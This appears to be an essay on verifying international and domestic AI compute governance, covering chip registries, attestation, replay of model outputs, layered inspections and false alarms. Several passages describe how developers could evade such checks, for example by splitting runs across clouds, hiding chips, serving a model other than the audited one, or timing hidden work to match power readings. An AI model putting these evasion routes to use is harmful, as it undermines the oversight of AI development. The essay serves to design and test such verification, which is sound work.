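A conventional frontier data center is hard to hide because satellites can photograph it and it uses a lot of electricity. Many small sites are harder to find. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training spread over small groups of chips that exchange compressed updates over the internet. Each group was below the strictest proposed registration threshold, equivalent to 16 H100 chips. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

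The highest figure, 10²⁶ operations, overstates what the developer would get. Memory limits would force it to train a small model for an inefficiently long time, so Rahman estimates that the result would be no better than a model from a well-planned conventional run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The simulation also extrapolates far from real experiments, the largest of which was Covenant-72B. Still, lawmakers who regulate training above a fixed amount of computing can't assume that the hardware will be easy to spot.

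A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of a training run below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering rules. To detect this, cloud companies would have to share information about customers, as banks do.

Rahman considers bandwidth caps and internet monitoring likely to fail against scattered sites, because their traffic could look like ordinary household traffic, and recommends a registry that records who owns each chip from manufacture to disposal. Training across scattered sites is less efficient and so needs more chips, which makes a registry especially useful against it. Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips. If 5 percent weren't where their owners said, checking 90 chips would give a 99 percent chance of finding at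 least one missing.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away. This doesn't work for older chips that lack the feature, and a registry can't list chips that a state makes or smuggles in secret. Finding those secret chips is mainly a job for intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15 percent. It argues that chips are probably easier to count than missiles, but that outsiders probably couldn't tell whether China had diverted 5 percent of its chips.

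That share sets a floor on what the other methods can achieve. Suppose a developer hides a fraction h of its chips, and limits on the rest slow training there by a factor I. At best, its capacity for undeclared training is

$$h+\frac{1-h}{I}$$

of what it would be without any restrictions. If it hides 5 percent, a slowdown of 10 leaves it with 14.5 percent, and a slowdown of 1,000 leaves it with 5.1 percent. Making the limits 100 times stricter still leaves the developer with about a third of the capacity. If it could hide only 0.1 percent of its chips, the same change would cut the capacity from about 10 percent to 0.2 percent.

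The verifier also has to account for how the chips it knows about spend their time. It could rerun a sample of declared tasks, measure how much computing and memory they need, and compare the total with what the machines can provide. If 10,000 chips could deliver 240,000 chip-hours a day and the declared tasks explained 228,000, at most 5 percent would be available for anything else. In practice the gap may be much larger, because chips generating text for users often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The verifier would have to show that this spare capacity was not used for undeclared training.

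A verifier can learn little about model designs from the total training computation and the share of chips used for training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that these figures aren't enough to detect covert development, so a verifier also needs evidence about individual workloads.

### The model people actually use

A developer could train a permitted model, pass every check and then serve a different one. It could also keep the approved weights and change the serving program, for example to feed hidden states back into the model. Neither the training record nor an audit of the checkpoint would reveal this.

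Models in use often differ from their published versions even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Companies often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is enough to change a model's answers.

A verifier can expose a crude model swap by asking the model questions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that uses eight carefully chosen questions to tell 42 versions of language models apart with more than 95 percent accuracy. But it also cites research that found software tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. A model given a short extra phase of training might answer all eight questions the same way as the approved model.

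Attestation can provide evidence that a service is running particular files. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud already offers a form of attestation in which a public policy specifies the approved versions of the model's weights, the software that runs them and the model's standing instructions. Like any attestation, this is much weaker evidence if the developer owns the machines.

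A verifier can replay a random sample of real answers, using the verified checkpoint and the approved serving program, without having to trust the developer's hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers reports that auditors can reproduce answers exactly, even on different hardware, if they know the details of the developer's setup. An exact match would be strong evidence against a subtly different model, provided the answers were long enough that two models would be unlikely to produce the same ones by chance.

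If the developer compresses the weights before serving them, the compressed file won't have the same hash as the final checkpoint. The developer would have to declare the conversion so that the verifier could repeat it and confirm that it produces the served file. Every later update would have to be declared and checked in the same way, and a model may be updated many times after release.

The sample also has to include the developer's own requests, or the replays would miss a model that it keeps for its own researchers.

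## Which methods are ready, and for which verifier?

A regulator could use several of these methods now on a company in its own country. A state checking on a rival would first need a treaty that grants it access, and much of the equipment it would need exists only as a design or a small prototype.

### What a regulator could start with

Oversight bodies in the EU, the US and China already conduct audits, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the rules behind them rely on developers' self-reporting, which doesn't replace outside checks.

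A regulator can test some of the reported figures cheaply. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggest calculating the amount of training computation in two ways, from the model and from the hardware. The usual formulas are

$$C\approx 6ND\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\approx n\,t\,p\,u$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, n the number of chips, t the running time, p a chip's advertised speed and u the fraction of that speed the software achieves. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of a false report.

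Even with that margin, a regulator could wrongly suspect an honest developer. OPEN-1B's weight and token counts imply about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. Its 32,000 chip-hours, at 40 percent of the H100's advertised speed for 16-bit numbers, imply 4.6 × 10²², 12 times as many. The software that made the run reproducible probably used the chips inefficiently, but a regulator who didn't know that might suspect a lot of hidden training. Meanwhile, a developer who secretly ran a model's layers twice would only double the computation, which is within the normal difference between the two methods' estimates.

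Cloud companies could provide independent figures, since they already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult for the EU, because about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. The figures are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied.

The same study recommends that developers notify the regulator when they commit chips to the main run, from a few days to two weeks before it starts, because estimates of the computation are too uncertain before then. A rule on architecture could require notice much earlier. By the study's timeline, developers choose an architecture one to three months before training and confirm it in small experiments two to six weeks before. The regulator could use the extra time to calculate the model's depth and set the seed and checkpoint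 schedule.

Rerunning sampled training steps is probably the regulator's best option for verifying the training method. It requires no new chips if the developer already trains reproducibly. No regulator seems to have tried it on a frontier model.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for a domestic verifier, and there is now a working example of how to protect it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. Attestation let both sides approve the code first. Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions then went into a protected environment on Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. AVERI was testing the model's behavior, but the same arrangement could run a program that checks a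 training specification. A rival state would be less comfortable with this arrangement because Google owned the hardware.

### Six layers for rival states

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements: security features in the AI chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to handle every verification task by itself, from checking declared runs to finding hidden chips. In the sensor layer, for example, physically secured chips would rerun declared work, and meters would show whether that work accounts for all the computing.

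They think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the chip and device layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they relied on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against attacks.

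Harack, Trager and colleagues are more willing to give a date in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. They judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". They concluded this despite assuming that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss, and that militaries would use AI for secret work. One of their schemes combines simple verification devices in each data center with a separate data center, verified by both sides, that analyzes the evidence confidentially.

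The main technical disagreement is about that shared data center. If Cankaya is right that rivals can't jointly trust a complex chip, the center would need two sets of machines, each trusted by one side. Erben and colleagues are also more cautious than the Oxford group about hardware that monitors training from end to end. They write that the technology isn't available and that using it comprehensively would take a concerted global effort.

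In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. They stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. The two governments could discuss such arrangements in the AI safety talks that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could easily disrupt those talks.

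If governments fund the work seriously, the methods might become usable roughly as follows:

| Method | Domestic regulator | Rival state | What it could show about a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of code, logs and checkpoints | Now | Now, if a treaty grants access, but it exposes secrets | The architecture, and part of the training method |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Now, though a government can coach or threaten staff | Whatever the staff know |
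| Reruns of sampled steps | Now, if training is reproducible | About three years, on isolated machines | The architecture and much of the training method |
| Attestation | Now, on rented chips | Only with new chips | Which program ran |
| Power sensors | Within three years | Within three years | Little more than whether training is taking place |
| Network taps with reruns | Within three years | About three years at the edge of a data center, longer inside it | Which model answered users, or how training ran if the taps are between servers |
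| Zero-knowledge proofs of pre-training | Mid-2029 at the earliest | Mid-2029 at the earliest | The architecture and update rule, without revealing them |
| Guarantee processors | Only with new chips | Only with new chips that both sides trust | The operations the chips performed |

The dates for rival states depend on work starting well before a treaty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to have a prototype of their cryptographic proofs in 36 months, and they argue that the method must exist before negotiations begin. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

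Cankaya aims to design equipment that governments could install on existing AI hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya doesn't yet know, for example, whether the light in taps between servers will be strong enough after splitting, or whether factories could make enough of these taps in time.

### What the engineers are testing

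Amodo Design, the engineering firm behind the memory-wipe experiments, grades the field's progress in a regular status report. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes the grades. The algorithms for rerunning work have progressed a good deal, while almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. Four areas are "not on track":

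- security of the servers that rerun the work
- reporting of the results
- assurance that taps are correctly installed
- physical security and audits

Attempts to break the rerun systems haven't started.

Lucid is setting up a testbed to address that last problem. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for its own work. The institute will plan attacks on the system, including forged attestations, falsified power readings and physical tampering, without showing Lucid the plan. The project runs for 18 months, and the partners have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. Lucid has announced its targets but no results yet.

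One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent on standard benchmarks. Meeting it wouldn't show that the method resists cheating, since a developer can schedule hidden work to match the declared energy use. The institute's attempts to falsify the readings should therefore be more informative than the benchmark score.

The testbed will check where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model is on them. These checks don't show how the model was built. But confirming which model is on the chips would be a useful last step in showing that, if a verified training record ended at the same weights.

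Amodo is building its own pilot on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, which checks a model's answers by rerunning them. The paper gives three examples of claims that verification could support: that chips are serving users rather than training models, that a particular tested model is in use, and that training follows agreed code and data. Only the last would be enough to check compliance with a rule on model designs, and a pilot that reruns answers doesn't test it.

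Politics partly explains this emphasis. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. Verifying a slowdown may only require knowing whether chips are being used for training. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended a public-private consortium with shared hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center. Amodo and Lucid have asked governments which claims matter most to them, so a regulator interested in architecture could still influence what the two groups test.

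The results so far are a good argument for publishing failures. Amodo Design had to correct its first estimates of how long a memory wipe takes, because they didn't properly account for all the easily recalculated numbers that the process must generate and discard to be secure. In the corrected calculation, filling 130 gigabytes requires generating about 2,000 times as many numbers as would fit there, which takes 61 hours with a single chain. Splitting the memory into sections reduced the time to a practical level, as long as the disks are excluded.

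These systems are also tiny compared with a frontier cluster. Lucid's has 16 chips, and the company describes scaling up to 100,000 as unsolved.

### How much do extra layers help?

Suppose three independent checks each miss a violation half the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or one in eight.

A shared weakness can remove most of that gain. Suppose that in a fifth of cases a flaw in common software blinds all three checks, and that in the remaining cases each misses 37.5 percent of violations. Each check still misses half of all violations, but the chance that all three miss one is now

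$$0.2+0.8\times0.375^3\approx0.24$$

or nearly one in four. A cheater who discovered the flaw could exploit it every time, and the three checks together would then catch nothing.

Some of Baker and colleagues' layers share parts. Taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyze their data, and sharing those computers would expose both to the same faults. Whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if a government frightens its researchers into silence. A rule on designs adds another shared part, the program that decides whether a design complies. If that program misclassifies a new architecture, every technical layer that uses it will make the same mistake.

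Extra checks also help only with the task they cover. A fourth check on declared runs wouldn't make hidden chips any easier to find.

### What happens after an alarm

More checks mean more false alarms. If each of three checks raises a false alarm in 1 percent of inspections, about 3 percent of inspections will produce at least one. If one site in 100 is cheating and the checks together catch seven out of eight violations, fewer than a quarter of the sites with an alarm would actually be cheating.

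Requiring at least two checks to flag a violation would cut false alarms to about 0.03 percent. But if each check catches only half of violations, two or more will flag only half of them, so the verifier would catch no more than it would with a single check. It makes more sense to let one alarm prompt a closer look and require stronger evidence for an accusation.

People disagree about how much to rely on crude alarms. Baker and colleagues regard methods that only classify workloads as coarse and supplementary. One reader, commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's working paper, would make them the main part of a near-term system, as an early warning. That could work under a ban on training, but if only some designs were forbidden, permitted training would constantly set off the alarm.

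Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If two million honest workloads were rerun each day and one in 100,000 failed to match, the verifier would have 20 mismatches to explain. An agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated each one as deliberate, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning. But if the verifier accepted every excuse about faulty equipment, cheating would carry little risk. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to catalog the common false alarms and their causes before anyone deploys the system. The two sides would also agree in advance on how to investigate each mismatch and attribute it to error or malice. How to design an investigation that both would accept is still an open question.

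The verifier may also have to work out who was responsible. A customer could break the rules without its cloud company knowing, or a company could do so without its government knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations, since they should notice them before international inspectors do. A report would direct suspicion at the party reported, and a cloud company or government that failed to report a violation would look complicit. This requirement would probably work better for large undeclared runs than for forbidden designs, because a cloud company can see that a customer is training a model but may not know how.

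### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic readings couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

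An AI agreement could likewise limit chips or total computing without covering designs. The conflict between assurance and secrecy is particularly sharp for designs because the architecture and training method are both what the verifier needs to check and what the developer wants to keep secret. Better analysis won't necessarily resolve this conflict. Daley notes that AI tools that find more violations in the evidence can also extract more secrets from it.
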